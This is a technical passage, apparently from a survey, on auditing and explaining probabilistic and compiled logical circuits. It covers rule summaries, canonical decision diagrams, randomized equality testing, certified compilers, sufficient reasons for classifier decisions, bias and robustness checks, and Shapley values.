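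The company cares more about precision than about finding every suitable song, and at a precision of 0.816, almost one song in five is wrong. Some versions of the decision-tree method also had a precision above 0.99 on single concepts, but missed more songs. PUTPUT's queries therefore work better as drafts for an expert to correct than as finished playlists.

### What the summaries discard

PUTPUT's formula contains no probabilities, so a reader can't tell from it whether one accepted state is a thousand times as probable as another. There is also no guarantee of how well the pruned formula matches the high-probability states. The F1 score measures the match only on the records in the database.

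PUTPUT and ExSPN also remove rare cases to keep their descriptions short. A valve that sticks in one shutdown in 1,000 would probably appear in neither summary, although the circuit can compute the exact probability of an accident when the valve sticks. The summaries would therefore omit the cases that matter most to an auditor concerned about rare failures.

A written report can avoid some of these losses by taking its figures directly from the circuit. In *DeepNotebooks*, Völcker, Molina and colleagues describe a program that trains a circuit on a table of data and writes a report. The report lists the strongest correlations, describes the groups under the sum nodes and shows which variables most affect each prediction. The program uses templates to turn these results into sentences, for example saying that "there is a strong negative dependency between" two named variables.

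The correlations are exact for the circuit because the program computes them the same way as the means and covariances described earlier. By default, the report includes only the top five results of each kind. That gives an auditor a useful place to start, but a pattern that involves three variables at once could easily be missing.

### Circuits over named concepts

Another approach is to keep the circuit small and give it only variables that people understand. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, do this for images. A neural network estimates attributes such as the colour, shape, symbol and text of a traffic sign. A circuit over the attributes and the type of sign then makes the prediction:

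P(class | image) = Σ P_circuit(class | attributes) × P_network(attributes | image)

The sum runs over all combinations of attributes, and the network's probability for a combination is the product of its probabilities for the individual attributes. If the network gives "red" a probability of 0.9, "circle" 0.9 and "slash" 0.8, the combination has probability 0.648. If the circuit assigns probability 1 to "no entry" given a red circle with a slash, this combination adds 0.648 to the probability of that sign.

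The researchers built one kind of circuit with LearnSPN and another by hand. The hand-built circuit has one product node for each rule, such as "red, circle, slash, no entry", and a single sum node whose weights initially show how often each rule occurs in the training data. It is about as readable as a circuit can be, though a long list of rules still takes time to read.

The table compares their accuracy with that of an ordinary neural network and a concept bottleneck model, which also recognises concepts first but then uses a simple linear formula.

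| Task | Attributes | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck | Learned circuit | Hand-built circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two handwritten digits | 2 | 99.1% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Traffic signs | 4 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Faces, 127 classes | 5 | 37.0% | 16.6% | 33.7% | 31.7% |
| Animals, 50 species | 4 | 93.4% | 82.3% | 87.3% | 68.5% |

The readable design is almost as accurate as the ordinary network when a few attributes determine the answer. On animals, however, the hand-built circuit is 25 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, and the learned circuit is six points less accurate.

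The animal results also depend heavily on a final stage that trains the network and the circuit together, which raised the hand-built circuit's accuracy from 23.5% to 68.5%. This stage rewards only correct species, not correct attributes, so the network could start using "brown" to signal something other than colour. The stage can also change the rules' weights, which then no longer show how often each rule occurs. An auditor should check after this stage that the attributes still match what people see in the images.

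The neural network contains most of what a person still can't read. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it might recognise an attribute from the background instead of the object. An auditor can see that the model predicted "no entry" because it recognised a red circle with a slash, but not why it recognised a slash.

Separating the two parts allows some guarantees. If the attributes contain everything relevant to the class and are independent given the image, the model's average error is at most the sum of the errors for the individual attributes plus twice the circuit's error, with all errors measured as total variation distances. With four attributes at 0.01 each and a circuit at 0.02, the average error is at most 0.08. The first condition fails if somebody leaves out an important attribute. Without the text attribute, for example, the model can't tell one speed limit sign from another.

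Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, studied small changes to an image meant to fool the model. They proved that these changes can't shift the class probabilities further, in total variation distance, than they shift the attribute probabilities. The circuit therefore never amplifies an attack, but it doesn't stop one either. If an attack makes the network predict blue instead of red, the circuit will correctly compute the class probabilities from the wrong colour.

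They reduced this problem by letting combinations close to a known sign count towards that sign. If any two signs differ in at least three attributes, a combination with one wrong attribute is still closest to the right sign. This makes attacks harder, but there is a trade-off with accuracy on ordinary images.

### Names from a grammar or a list of rules

A circuit can also take its names from a grammar. *ExplainFuzz* (Baiget, Maene and colleagues, 2026) generates inputs for testing software, such as database queries. It creates a sum node for each grammar symbol and each stretch of text the symbol might cover. One node might represent "words 5 to 9 form a condition", and its children are the ways the grammar allows that condition to split into smaller parts. The hidden variables therefore have a meaning before training begins.

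This didn't make the circuits less accurate overall. In five of seven formats, they predicted new inputs better than a hidden Markov model did. For database queries, their perplexity was 1.34, compared with 1.41 for the hidden Markov model and 1.52 for a grammar with one fixed probability per rule.

The circuit is still large, because a text of up to 35 words has 630 possible stretches, each of which needs its own node for every symbol. The same symbol can also have different weights in different places, so a reader can't predict how it behaves from its name alone. Baiget and colleagues explain the model mainly through queries, such as the probability that an input contains a particular keyword. Their experiments measured how realistic the generated inputs were and how many bugs they triggered, not whether people understood the circuit.

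A circuit can also help shorten a different readable model. In *Probabilistic Circuits for Knowledge Graph Completion with Reduced Rule Sets*, Patil, Lee and colleagues (2025) start with thousands of logical rules for filling in missing facts in a database. They train a circuit on which rules tend to apply together, then use its probabilities to choose a smaller set. On UMLS, a medical dataset, 1,000 rules did as well as 20,000 had before. Each rule is readable, and an average prediction used 26 rules instead of 59, but reading all 1,000 would still take a person a long time. The circuit that chose them is also no easier to read.

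### The gap in size

ExSPN's largest circuit had 342 product nodes, and PUTPUT's digit circuits had an average size of 4,542. Several circuits in the PyJuice speed tests had about a million nodes or more, and one had two billion edges. Neither method appears to have a published test on circuits of that size. The newer work on named concepts avoids the problem by building circuits differently.

ExSPN kept about one rule for every 15 product nodes on Plants. At the same rate, a circuit with a million product nodes would give about 67,000 rules. ExSPN also copies a shared node once for every path that leads to it. If each product node had 256 parents in each of ten layers, a node at the bottom could need about 10^24 copies. PUTPUT doesn't need these copies, but it has to test the removal of input nodes one at a time, which would be slow for a very large circuit.

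The circuits that ExSPN summarised may also have been less accurate. Its Plants circuit had an average log-likelihood of −14.03, compared with about −12.98 for LearnSPN in Ju's tests. This comparison is rough because the researchers prepared the data differently.

### Evidence from human readers

No published study appears to have tested whether people can predict a probabilistic circuit's behaviour from the circuit itself or from a summary of it. The closest evidence comes from studies of other models.

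For *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), researchers recruited 600 people for six experiments on explanations of different lengths and kinds. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanations, describes six experiments with sets of logical rules. Longer explanations led to less accurate answers, slower responses and lower ratings. This supports shortening circuits, but it doesn't show that a short summary is enough to understand one.

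A study of text classifiers, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), gives more reason for doubt. In it, 173 people guessed how a model would classify reviews and then edited the reviews to make the model less confident. None of the explanations helped people guess the model's output, not even the weights of a logistic regression, which is one of the simplest models in use. The weights did help people choose effective edits.

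A similar study of circuits would be easy to score. Researchers could give people the 23 rules for Plants, ask how likely a plant found in one region is to also grow in another, and compare their answers with the exact probabilities from the circuit.

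## What do canonical compiled circuits let an auditor check?

An auditor can find out whether a circuit has changed without reading it. Suppose a plant's engineers rewrite the rule that triggers an automatic shutdown and claim that the new version behaves like the old one. If the rule has 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^100 combinations, too many to test one by one. A program can instead compile both versions into a canonical form, in which each function has exactly one circuit. The two versions behave the same if and only if their circuits are identical.

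### Forms of compiled circuit

Compiled rules are logical circuits, made of "and" and "or" nodes over variables and negated variables. A common type of compiler picks a variable, works out what remains of the formula when that variable is true and when it is false, and joins the two results with an "or" node. If the remaining conditions fall into groups that share no variables, it compiles each group separately and joins them with an "and" node. It stores its results so it can reuse them if the same remaining formula comes up again. The finished circuit is decomposable and deterministic, so a program can smooth it and then count the inputs that make it true by replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition.

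In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2002) compared more than a dozen forms by how compact they are and which operations they make fast. They advise listing the operations an application needs, then choosing the most compact form that supports them all. The table shows three forms from their map and the sentential decision diagram, which Darwiche introduced in *SDD* (2011). For some functions, each form needs exponentially larger circuits than the one above it.

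| Form | Requirements | Canonical? | Counting true inputs | Testing whether two circuits are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNNF (decomposable negation normal form) | Decomposable | No | Hard | Hard |
| d-DNNF | Decomposable and deterministic | No | Fast | Fast only with a small chance of error |
| Sentential decision diagram (SDD) | Follows a vtree and splits each decision into exclusive cases | Yes, for a given vtree | Fast | Fast for the same vtree |
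| Ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) | Tests one variable at a time in a fixed order | Yes, for a given order | Fast | Fast, even for different orders |

A d-DNNF is not canonical because there are many ways to divide a function into exclusive cases. For example, "p or t" can be written as either "p, or else t without p" or "t, or else p without t".

An OBDD is like a decision tree in which identical branches merge. To make it canonical, a program also removes every test whose two outcomes lead to the same node. Each remaining node then represents a different function, obtained from the original by fixing the values of the earlier variables. The original function and the variable order determine these functions and therefore the diagram.

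An SDD can test several variables at once. Van den Broeck and Darwiche (2015), in *On the Role of Canonicity in Knowledge Compilation*, give the example "(a and b) or (b and c) or (c and d)", with a vtree that separates a and b from c and d. The root has three cases:

- If a and b are both true, the function is true.
- If b is true and a is false, the function equals c.
- If b is false, the function equals "c and d".

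The SDD is compressed if no two cases at the same node have the same result. Splitting the last case into "a true" and "a false" would break this rule, because both would give "c and d". A compressed SDD is canonical if it also has no trivial decisions.

### Comparing two versions of a rule

Let p mean that the pressure alarm sounded, t that the temperature alarm sounded and b that an operator pressed the stop button. The old rule shuts the plant down if "(p and t) or (p and b)". The new rule is "p and (t or b)". With the order p, t, b, both rules compile to the same OBDD with three tests:

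1. If p is false, don't shut down. Otherwise test t.
2. If t is true, shut down. Otherwise test b.
3. Shut down if b is true.

If the original and rewritten rules compile to the same diagram, the rewrite did not change their meaning. This comparison takes constant time if the program keeps all its diagrams in one place and never stores the same node twice. An auditor can also find rules that can never apply, because every contradiction compiles to the single node "false".

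Now suppose a third version shuts the plant down if any two of the three signals are present. Its OBDD has four tests, so this rule is different. To find out where it differs from the second version, a program can combine the two diagrams with "exclusive or". The resulting diagram is true wherever the rules disagree, and its size is at most proportional to the product of the two original sizes. Here it is true for one of the eight possible inputs, in which the temperature alarm sounds and the operator presses the button but the pressure alarm stays silent.

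The number of such inputs doesn't show how often the rules will disagree in practice. If p, t and b are independent, with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 5%, the rules disagree in 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.9% of cases. If the signals are dependent, the auditor also needs a compatible probabilistic circuit for them.

Canonical forms exist for distributions too. *Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams* (Kisa, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2014) attaches probabilities to the branches of an SDD and proves that each distribution has only one compressed circuit of this kind for a given vtree. In the paper's example, students choose from four courses, and prerequisites allow only 9 of the 16 combinations. The root divides students into those who take Logic (30%), those who take Knowledge Representation without Logic (10%) and those who take neither (60%). These groups depend only on observed facts,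 and every weight is a conditional probability, such as the 80% chance that a student who takes Logic also takes Knowledge Representation.

If that 80% were the only thing that changed the following year, an auditor could find the change by comparing the two circuits. But retraining usually changes most weights slightly, so canonicity shows only that the distributions differ, which the auditor already expected.

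### The price of a canonical form

Suppose a plant has n pairs of sensors and shuts down if both sensors in any pair report a fault:

(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) or … or (x2n−1 and x2n)

An OBDD that tests the sensors in this order needs one node per sensor and two end nodes, or 2n + 2 in total. Before each pair, all that matters is whether an earlier pair has already triggered a shutdown.

If the OBDD instead tests the first sensor of every pair before any of the second sensors, it has to keep track of which first sensors reported a fault. There are 2^n possibilities, and each leaves a different condition on the second sensors. The diagram needs 2^n − 1 nodes for the first sensors, another 2^n − 1 for the second sensors and two end nodes, or 2^(n+1) in total. With 20 pairs, this order gives 2,097,152 nodes, compared with 42 for the good order.

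Both diagrams are canonical, but for different orders. An auditor who receives diagrams from two suppliers therefore can't just compare them node by node. *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams* (Berkholz and Micun, 2026) reports that OBDDs with different orders can be tested for equality in polynomial time, but that nobody knows whether the same is true of SDDs with different vtrees.

Van den Broeck and Darwiche demonstrate another problem with SDDs using a function that finds the first active selector among y1 to ym and returns the matching reading from x1 to xm. They also include an irrelevant variable z. The vtree first separates z from everything else, then separates the readings from the selectors.

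An uncompressed SDD can list 2m + 1 cases, such as "the third selector is the first active one, and reading 3 is 1", and its total size is on the order of m². Compression merges all cases with the result "true" into one. The diagram then has to split this merged case into readings and selectors, and each of the 2^m combinations of readings leaves a different condition on the selectors. With 30 readings, there are more than a billion cases.

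As a result, combining two small canonical SDDs can produce an exponentially larger one, and so can fixing one variable's value. An auditor who only wants to count disagreements can avoid this by leaving the combined diagram uncompressed, because counting doesn't require a canonical form. Such growth may also be rare in practice. When Van den Broeck and Darwiche built SDDs by combining smaller ones, compressing at each step worked much better than leaving them uncompressed.

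*A canonical generalization of OBDD* (Capelli, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tree decision diagrams, which avoid the problem. These diagrams follow a vtree, and their canonical form is also the smallest for that vtree. A program can combine two of them in polynomial time. Berkholz and Micun added a method that rebuilds a diagram for a different vtree in time polynomial in the sizes of the old and new diagrams, so an auditor can compare diagrams with different vtrees. But for some functions, the smallest tree decision diagram is exponentially larger than the smallest SDD.

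### Testing equality with random numbers

Most learned circuits have no canonical form. An auditor can still test whether two of them represent the same distribution by giving their indicators random numbers instead of 0s and 1s.

The test works because a smooth, decomposable circuit over discrete variables computes a multilinear polynomial, in which no indicator is squared. Two circuits that represent the same distribution compute the same polynomial, so they return the same value whatever numbers replace the indicators. Circuits for different distributions compute different polynomials, which agree at only a small share of possible points.

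For yes-or-no variables, it is enough to choose one random number per variable for "yes" and set the indicator for "no" to 1. Take three of the loan circuits described earlier, with x1 = 3 and x2 = 2:

| Loan circuit | Value at the root |
|---|---|
| Original, with three groups | 2.966 |
| Last two groups merged | 2.966 |
| Split by decision, with rounded weights | 2.96516 |

The first two circuits represent exactly the same distribution. The third differs slightly because its weights were rounded to three decimal places.

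Suppose there are n variables and the program picks each number from m equally likely values. If the circuits differ, the test detects this with probability at least

(1 − 1/m)^n.

The difference between the two polynomials has the form A + rB, where r is the random number for one variable, and A and B depend only on the others. If B is not zero, at most one value of r makes the difference zero. Each variable therefore adds at most 1/m to the chance that two different polynomials give the same value.

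Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues give this bound for logical circuits in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025), using one minus the random number for "no". If m is at least 2n, a single test detects a difference at least half the time, so 20 independent tests miss it less than once in a million. With n = 1,000 variables and m = 2 × 10^18 possible values, one test brings the chance of a miss below 10^−15. A program can keep the numbers short by working with remainders after division by a large prime.

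Logical circuits must be deterministic for this test, so that each input counts only once. Probabilistic circuits don't need to be.

The test only shows whether two circuits differ. The auditor can find an input where they differ by fixing one variable at a time, always choosing a value for which the test still detects a difference. With 1,000 variables, this takes at least 1,000 more tests.

With floating-point weights, the bound no longer applies. Two circuits for the same distribution can return slightly different values because they add numbers in a different order, so the auditor has to allow a tolerance. But a tolerance can hide real differences. If one circuit moves a probability of 10^−20 from one state to another, rounding will usually erase the change, because standard floating-point numbers have only about 16 significant digits. The test could therefore miss differences in the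 probabilities of the rare events that an auditor worries about.

Every floating-point number is an exact fraction, so a program can convert the stored weights and run the test with remainders modulo a large random prime instead. A difference of 10^−20 is then as easy to detect as one of 0.1, and the prime is very unlikely to hide it. But this version also treats harmless rounding as a difference, as with the third loan circuit. To check whether two distributions are close enough, the auditor needs a measure of distance.

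### Proof that the circuit matches the formula

Comparing two circuits can't reveal a compiler bug that affects both in the same way. If the compiler drops the same safety condition from the old and new rules, the circuits may be identical but wrong.

Developers often look for compiler bugs by comparing the results of different programs. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) reports that three ways of counting solutions gave the same answer in every test of its compiler. A certified compiler produces a proof for each circuit. A separate program can check this proof, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the compiler.

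The proof has to show that the circuit and the formula are true for the same inputs. Suppose the formula is a list of conditions, each with several alternatives, such as "p or t". Checking that the circuit accepts no input that breaks a condition takes one upward pass per condition. An input node guarantees the condition if it is one of the alternatives. An "and" node guarantees it if at least one child does, and an "or" node guarantees it if all its children do.

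It is harder to show that the circuit accepts every input that satisfies the formula. *Knowledge compilation languages as proof systems* (2019) does this by labelling each dead end in the circuit with a condition that fails there. Bryant and colleagues use a list of small logical steps, each with references to the earlier steps it follows from.

Their proof also shows that the circuit is deterministic. An auditor can't establish determinism just by listing scopes, and Capelli and colleagues note that deciding it for even one "or" node in a decomposable circuit is coNP-complete.

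Bryant and colleagues tested their system on 180 formulas from a 2022 competition, the largest with 2.75 million conditions. The D4 compiler finished 123 of them within 4,000 seconds each. The researchers fully verified 111 of the resulting circuits and proved one direction for seven more. Verification typically took 12.5 times as long as compilation. None of the four circuits with more than a billion nodes and edges was fully verified.

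Programs that check proofs can have bugs too. Bryant and colleagues found that an earlier system could accept a wrong circuit, because one of its rules for adding conditions guaranteed only that at least one solution would remain. For example, "x1 or x3" has six solutions over three variables, and the system allowed a compiler to add "x2 or not x3", which leaves only four.

In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) then found problems in Bryant and colleagues' system. Its fast checker gave the wrong count for 7 of 91 proofs. The slower checker, which its developers had verified in the proof language Lean, relied on two unproved statements, both of which Fichte and Szeider proved.

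Their own program turns each count into a Lean theorem. It succeeded for 96 of the same 180 formulas, with proof files of up to 33.9 GB. They also proved that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 ways to fill an 8 × 8 grid so that each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. That took 737 proof files totalling 7.9 TB and about 90 hours of checking. Anyone who relies on these theorems still has to trust Lean's core, its compiler and the software that runs the compiled code.

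In the grid example, Fichte and Szeider also proved that the formula describes the right grids. A bank's lending policy has no such mathematical definition, so a person has to check that the formula matches the policy. Bryant and colleagues ran D4 thousands of times without finding a wrong circuit, which suggests that a mismatch between the formula and the policy may be a greater risk than a compiler error.

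### Identical circuits can still be unreadable

Darwiche and Marquis distinguish languages that people can read and write from those that a program uses to answer questions quickly. They describe the most powerful of the compiled forms as "not suitable for humans to specify or interpret directly".

The sensor example shows why canonicity doesn't change this. The rule "shut down if both sensors in any pair report a fault" is easy to understand, but its canonical OBDD can have more than two million nodes. Canonicity does avoid the ambiguity of the loan circuits, where several descriptions of the applicants fit the same distribution, but only after somebody has chosen a variable order or vtree. They may choose one that keeps the circuit small rather than one that makes sense to a reader.

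Finding a better variable order can make a diagram easier to read. When the order puts paired sensors next to each other, the OBDD for 20 pairs has only 42 nodes, and a patient reader could spot the repeating pattern.

An auditor can also use an unreadable circuit to check a readable description, though someone has to come up with the description first. If an engineer suggests that the two-million-node diagram just detects a pair of faulty sensors, a program can compile that description in the same variable order and compare the two diagrams. If they match, the auditor can rely on the description instead of the diagram. If they don't, the program can count the inputs where the description is wrong.

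## Can a compiled classifier's decisions be explained with proof?

Someone refused a loan usually wants an explanation of that decision, not of the whole classifier. Once a program has compiled the classifier into a logical circuit, it can find a few facts about the applicant that force the refusal, and prove that the decision would be the same whatever the applicant's other details were.

### From a probability to a yes or no

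A Bayesian network classifier computes a probability and compares it with a threshold. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) point out in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* that the result is a yes-or-no function of the features. A program can therefore represent the classifier as an OBDD that makes the same decision on every input.

One of their examples is a naive Bayes classifier for university admissions. It uses four features: whether the applicant has work experience, has a good grade average, is applying for the first time and passed the entrance exam. It admits an applicant if the computed probability is at least 50%.

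Suppose the program tests work experience first and grades second. An applicant with both has a probability of at least 90.6% whatever the other two features are, so that branch ends in "admit". An applicant with neither has at most 0.6%, so that branch ends in "reject". An applicant with just one of the two is admitted only if they are applying for the first time and passed the exam. This rule is the same whichever one they have, so those branches merge. The finished diagram has five tests and covers all 16 kinds of applicant.

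The same idea works for any naive Bayes classifier. Once some features are known, the rest form a smaller naive Bayes classifier with a different starting probability. Branches merge if their smaller classifiers always make the same decision. With n yes-or-no features, the diagram has at most about 2^(n/2) nodes, and compiling it is NP-hard. A classifier that predicts the party of US House members from 16 votes was 91.0% accurate and compiled to 630 nodes, far fewer than the 65,536 possible voting records.

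*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) extended compilation to Bayesian networks of any structure with more than two classes. The paper's program stops exploring a branch as soon as the known features settle the decision. In a test on 554 problems with 13 to 30 features and a limit of four hours per problem, it finished 492, while the previous best program finished 166. The table shows four problems with 22 yes-or-no features each, which allow about 4.2 million inputs.

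| Variable to predict | Earlier program | New program | Nodes, earlier | Nodes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 11,708 s | 12 s | 47 | 5 |
| CNBG | 24,374 s | 30 s | 2,893 | 2,453 |
| MDA | 26,614 s | 1,936 s | 5,454 | 2,894 |
| VKE | 27,495 s | 262 s | 2,107 | 1,725 |

### Forests and neural networks

A decision tree is already close to a logical circuit. For a forest of trees that vote, a program can turn each tree into a circuit and add a circuit that counts the votes. It then has to compile the combined circuit, and the result may be far larger than the trees.

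Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, treat neural networks in a similar way, provided that every input and every neuron's output is 0 or 1. One of their example neurons outputs 1 if

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

If C is 0, the neuron outputs 1 when either A or B is 1, but if C is 1, both A and B must be 1. The program writes such a rule for each neuron, connects the rules the way the neurons are connected, and compiles the result into a sentential decision diagram.

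Researchers trained a small neural network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in 16 × 16-pixel black-and-white images. During training, its neurons had a smooth S-shaped output. The researchers then replaced this with a step function, so the proofs apply only to the altered network. The altered network was 98.74% accurate, and its circuit had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges.

The precision of the weights also affects whether a neuron can be compiled. With five-digit weights, all ten attempts to compile a single neuron with 256 pixels as inputs ran out of memory. Such a neuron was still 98.6% accurate with its weights cut to two digits.

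### Sufficient, necessary and complete reasons

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define a sufficient reason as a set of the input's values that forces the decision but would no longer force it if any value were dropped. For the rule "A and (B or C)" and an input where all three are 1, the sufficient reasons are {A, B} and {A, C}. The set {A, B, C} also forces the decision, but it isn't a sufficient reason because either B or C could be dropped.

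Only A is in both sufficient reasons, which makes it necessary. Changing one necessary value alone always reverses the decision, but changing two at once might not, because the new input can have its own sufficient reason for the same decision.

The complete reason joins all the sufficient reasons with "or", which here gives "A and (B or C)". For this input, it equals the whole rule because every value in the rule is true. For an input with A = B = 1 and C = 0, the complete reason is "A and B".

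A decision may have no necessary values. In the admissions example, an applicant with all four favourable features has three sufficient reasons: experience and grades; experience, first application and exam; and grades, first application and exam. No feature is in all three. Telling this applicant "we admitted you because of your grades" would be wrong, since the same applicant would also get in with poor grades. Darwiche and Hirth allow a "because" statement only if the decision has a single sufficient reason. They test claims such as "we would have refused you even with better grades, because you failed the exam" by changing the grades, computing the new complete reason and checking that it consists of the failed exam alone.

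*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) uses "necessary reason" more broadly, for a condition that the complete reason implies and that can't be made stronger. For "A and (B or C)", these conditions are "A" and "B or C". Each gives a smallest change that would reverse the decision, which is often what a rejected applicant wants to know. Here, the changes are switching off A or switching off both B and C.

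Explanations can be more informative when features have more than two values. In a diagnosis example from Zhang and Darwiche, a patient has high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive scan, and the classifier diagnoses type 2 of a disease. One sufficient reason is "high blood pressure and a normal heart rate". But the diagnosis would also be type 2 if the blood pressure were low or the heart rate were high. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes "general" sufficient reasons, which include such alternatives. In this example, the general reason is "blood pressure not normal and heart rate not low".

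### Finding reasons in one sweep

A program could search for sufficient reasons by trying every subset of the input's values, but the number of subsets doubles with each feature. Darwiche and Hirth instead compute the complete reason directly from the circuit. They start from a decomposable circuit in which every "or" node tests one variable, which is a strict form of determinism. For the rule "A and (B or C)", the circuit is

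A and [B or (not B and C)].

It might seem enough to delete everything that is false of the input. With all three values at 1, that removes "not B and C" and leaves "A and B", so the reason {A, C} is lost. The program therefore first adds an option to every "or" node for the case where the decision doesn't depend on the tested variable. If B is true, the bracket is true, and if B is false, it equals C. The bracket is therefore true for either value of B if C is true, and the program adds C:

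A and [B or (not B and C) or C].

Deleting the false parts now leaves "A and (B or C)", the correct complete reason.

Both steps take time proportional to the size of the circuit. They are correct at "and" nodes because decomposability lets any reason for one child combine with any reason for the other. At an "or" node, one extra option is enough because the node tests only one variable.

The resulting circuit contains only values that the input has, so no two parts of it can contradict each other. This makes further questions easy to answer. For example, to check whether A is necessary, the program sets A to false and tests in one pass whether the complete reason can still be true.

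Listing every sufficient reason can still be impractical. Suppose a machine has 30 pairs of switches and starts if at least one switch in each pair is on. When all 60 switches are on, each sufficient reason consists of one switch from each pair, so there are 2^30 reasons, or more than a billion. The complete reason is just "at least one switch in every pair is on". In the House example, one correctly classified Republican had 30 sufficient reasons, and the shortest contained nine of the 16 votes.

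### Checks for bias and robustness

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it includes a protected feature.

In one of their examples, a classifier admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Sex and hometown are protected features. A woman with good grades who passed the exam and comes from a rich town has two sufficient reasons for admission: grades and exam, and grades and hometown. The first includes no protected feature, so her admission is unbiased. The second includes hometown, which proves to an auditor, from this one unbiased decision, that the classifier itself is biased. Among women with good grades who failed the exam, it would admit those from rich towns and reject the rest.

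To test a decision for bias, the program replaces every unprotected value in the complete reason with "true" and checks whether the result is always true. This takes time linear in the size of the circuit, even if there are a billion sufficient reasons. The test finds only direct use of a protected feature, so a classifier that uses postcodes as a stand-in for race passes if nobody has marked postcodes as protected. The search for discrimination patterns can detect such indirect effects because it uses a distribution over applicants.

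The robustness of a decision is the smallest number of features that must change to flip it. On an OBDD, a program computes this number by finding the shortest path to the opposite decision, where an edge has length 0 if it matches the input's value for that feature and length 1 otherwise. Deciding whether an input has a given robustness is coNP-complete in general, but on an OBDD it takes one pass.

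Shi and colleagues also computed average robustness over all possible inputs. They compared two networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights to tell ones from twos. The networks were 98.18% and 96.93% accurate, but reversing a decision took an average of 11.77 pixel changes for the first and 3.62 for the second. Nearly all of the 2^256 images in these averages are random noise. On real test images the averages were 4.47 and 2.61, so the first network was still more robust, but by much less.

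### Shorter reasons that hold with high probability

A sufficient reason has to hold for every possible input, including ones that never occur. Suppose a classifier computes "A and (B or C)", where B and C are independent and each is 1 with probability 0.9. Knowing only that A is 1 then makes a positive decision 99% certain. A person might well prefer {A} as an explanation, even though it isn't a proof.

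Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, look for explanations of this kind, using a probabilistic circuit to model the distribution over inputs. The natural measure of an explanation is the probability that the decision stays the same when only the chosen features are known, but computing it is NP-hard even for naive Bayes models. They therefore choose the features that give the highest expected prediction, which a circuit can compute exactly for several kinds of classifier.

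A high expected prediction also guarantees that the decision is likely to stay the same. Let T be the threshold for a positive decision and U the highest prediction possible given the chosen features. Predictions that reverse the decision are below T, and the others are at most U, so

probability of the same decision > (expected prediction − T) / (U − T).

If the threshold is 0.5, the maximum prediction is 1 and the expected prediction is 0.9, the probability that the decision stays the same is above 0.8.

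On the Adult income data, reduced to 11 features, proofs needed an average of 4.3 features (39%). Two features (18%) were enough for an average probability of 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so a few explanations were considerably weaker.

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with Anchors, which tests an explanation on randomly altered versions of the input. For a classifier of handwritten threes and fives, Anchors had a target probability of 0.95, but its explanations reached only 0.66 under the circuit's distribution. Explanations of the same size from their method reached 0.86, and ten-pixel explanations reached 0.99. On the Adult data, Anchors did about as well as their method.

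These guarantees depend on the distribution. If B and C in the small example always fail together, knowing A makes the decision only 90% certain. Someone can also design an unusual input for which a probabilistic explanation fails, which is impossible with a proof.

### When exact Shapley values are computable

Many tools explain a decision by giving each feature a score. The most popular scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory and became common in machine learning through the software package SHAP. They are defined by revealing the features one at a time in some order and crediting each with the change it makes to the expected output. A feature's score is its average credit over all orders.

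For "A and (B or C)" with independent, equally likely values, the expected output is 0.375 before any value is known and 1 once all three are known to be true. A gets 0.458 of this 0.625 increase, and B and C get 0.083 each.

With n features there are 2^n sets of known features to consider, but Van den Broeck and colleagues found a shortcut for independent features. The program raises each feature's probability p of matching the input to (p + z)/(1 + z), computes the average output, and multiplies it by (1 + z)^n. In the resulting polynomial, the coefficient of z^k is the sum of the expected outputs over all sets of k known features. For "B or C", the polynomial is 0.75 + 2z + z². The 0.75 is the average with neither value known, the 2 is the sum of the two averages with one known, and the 1 is the output with both known. Repeating this for n + 1 values of z gives enough equations to find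 all the coefficients, and the Shapley values can be calculated from such sums.

For independent features, exact Shapley values are therefore about as hard to compute as the average output, so the earlier results for averages also apply to them. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2020) proves that computing these values exactly is tractable for such circuits, but becomes #P-hard if either determinism or decomposability is missing. Compiling a classifier into such a circuit can therefore allow exact Shapley values to be computed for its yes-or-no decisions, if the circuit is small enough to build.

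Real features are rarely independent, and modeling their dependence makes Shapley values harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that even deciding whether a Shapley value exceeds a given number is NP-hard when the features follow a naive Bayes distribution. This holds even for a classifier that just outputs one of its features, because the other features still get scores if knowing them changes the expected value of that one. Decomposable probabilistic circuits include naive Bayes distributions, so the result applies to them too. For that classifier, a circuit can compute each expected output in one or two passes, but a Shapley value combines exponentially many of them. Computing exact Shapley values is also #P-hard when the training records themselves are used as the distribution.

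### Can exact Shapley values mislead?

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) that exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. A feature is irrelevant to a decision if it is in none of the sufficient reasons.

Suppose a bank approves applicants who have a job, savings and a clean record, and also approves all existing customers. It therefore approves a new customer who meets all three conditions. Those three facts together form the only sufficient reason for the decision, so being a new customer is irrelevant. But if all four features are independent and equally likely to be true or false, the three facts score 0.234 each and being a new customer scores −0.266, the largest score in magnitude.

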